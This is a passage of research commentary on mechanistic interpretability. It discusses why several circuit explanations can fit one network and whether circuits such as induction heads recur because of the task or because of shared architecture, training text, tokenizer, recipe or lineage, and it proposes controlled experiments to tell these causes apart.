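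Researchers usually look for an explanation of a network's behavior in one of two ways. They find a circuit that reproduces the behavior and then work out what its parts do, or they start with a possible algorithm and look for its steps inside the network. To test for those steps, they swap internal activity between inputs and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

Méloux and colleagues found that neither approach gave a single answer. Many subgraphs of one network computed XOR without error, and a single subgraph could have several valid interpretations. Two algorithms passed the swapping test perfectly in the same network, each in several locations. These explanations conflict because they describe different steps to the same output.

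When several descriptions fit the same model, it is hard to establish that two models use the same algorithm. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 50 possible descriptions and that a random ten of them pass every test in each of two models. A researcher who looks for a description that fits both models then has about a 92 percent chance of finding one. But if two researchers each study one model and report the first valid description they find, they will agree only 2 percent of the time. Whether the two models appear to share an algorithm can therefore depend on how researchers search for descriptions.

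The result comes from tiny networks and simple functions, and the tests may rule out more explanations in a task with many steps. Bayat Makou and colleagues take their findings as evidence that the problem persists in language models. They are right about circuits, but they did not look for competing algorithms.

Whether non-uniqueness matters depends on the purpose of the explanation. Méloux and colleagues note that researchers who only want to predict or change a model's behavior can accept any explanation that lets them do so. Claims about universality usually need more, because showing that training leads different models to the same algorithm requires distinguishing that algorithm from the alternatives in each model.

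### Reasons for recurrence other than the task

A circuit that passes every test and appears in every model may still recur for reasons that have little to do with the task. Language models have much in common before they learn anything, and some inherit weights from others. The more interesting explanation, universality, is that a task has few good solutions, so any system that learns it well will arrive at one of them. The table lists the main shared causes and comparisons that could isolate them.

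| Shared cause | How it could make a circuit recur | Useful comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Attention makes it easy to copy from earlier tokens | Another architecture trained on the same text, and untrained copies |
| Training text | Repeated names and phrases reward copying | The same architecture trained on text with few repeats |
| Tokenizer | Names split into several tokens create sequences to complete | The same text split into tokens differently |
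| Training recipe | Settings such as weight decay can make heads more alike | Copies that differ in one setting |
| Lineage | A model made by pruning another inherits its heads | Models with no common ancestor |

A standard example of the induction task, which Shi and colleagues also use, is to complete "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley". The task takes this form only because the tokenizer splits the name. If "Dursley" were one token, the model would have nothing to complete, although copying would still help it predict longer repeated phrases.

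Most of the comparisons so far hold several of these causes fixed. Models that differ only in their seed share the first four. If a circuit appears in all five of the Pythia models that Bayat Makou and colleagues studied, it probably doesn't depend on size in that range. But these models have so much else in common that together they are close to a single observation about whether a differently built model would have the circuit. Disagreement is more informative, because if a circuit varies even between retrained copies, the task and the shared causes together do not determine it.

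Researchers would have to vary the causes independently to separate them. Two architectures, two bodies of text and two tokenizers give eight combinations, so training each with three random seeds would require 24 models. This is feasible for small models, given that Bali and colleagues trained more than a thousand to study attention heads. If the circuit appeared with both tokenizers and both texts but in only one architecture, the architecture would be the likely cause. If it appeared in all 24 models, there would be much stronger evidence that the task itself produces the circuit.

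It would also help to vary how useful the circuit is during training. If induction heads form because copying improves predictions, they should be rarer or weaker in models trained on text where what follows a repeated sequence is random. If models that fail at a task have the supposed circuit as often as models that succeed, the task probably didn't produce it.

Someone looking for induction heads in the next transformer trained on web text can expect to find them, whether the heads come from the task, the text or the architecture. The cause of recurrence matters when one of these changes. A monitoring tool that relies on a circuit produced by a particular tokenizer could fail on the first model with a new tokenizer, even if every earlier model had the circuit.
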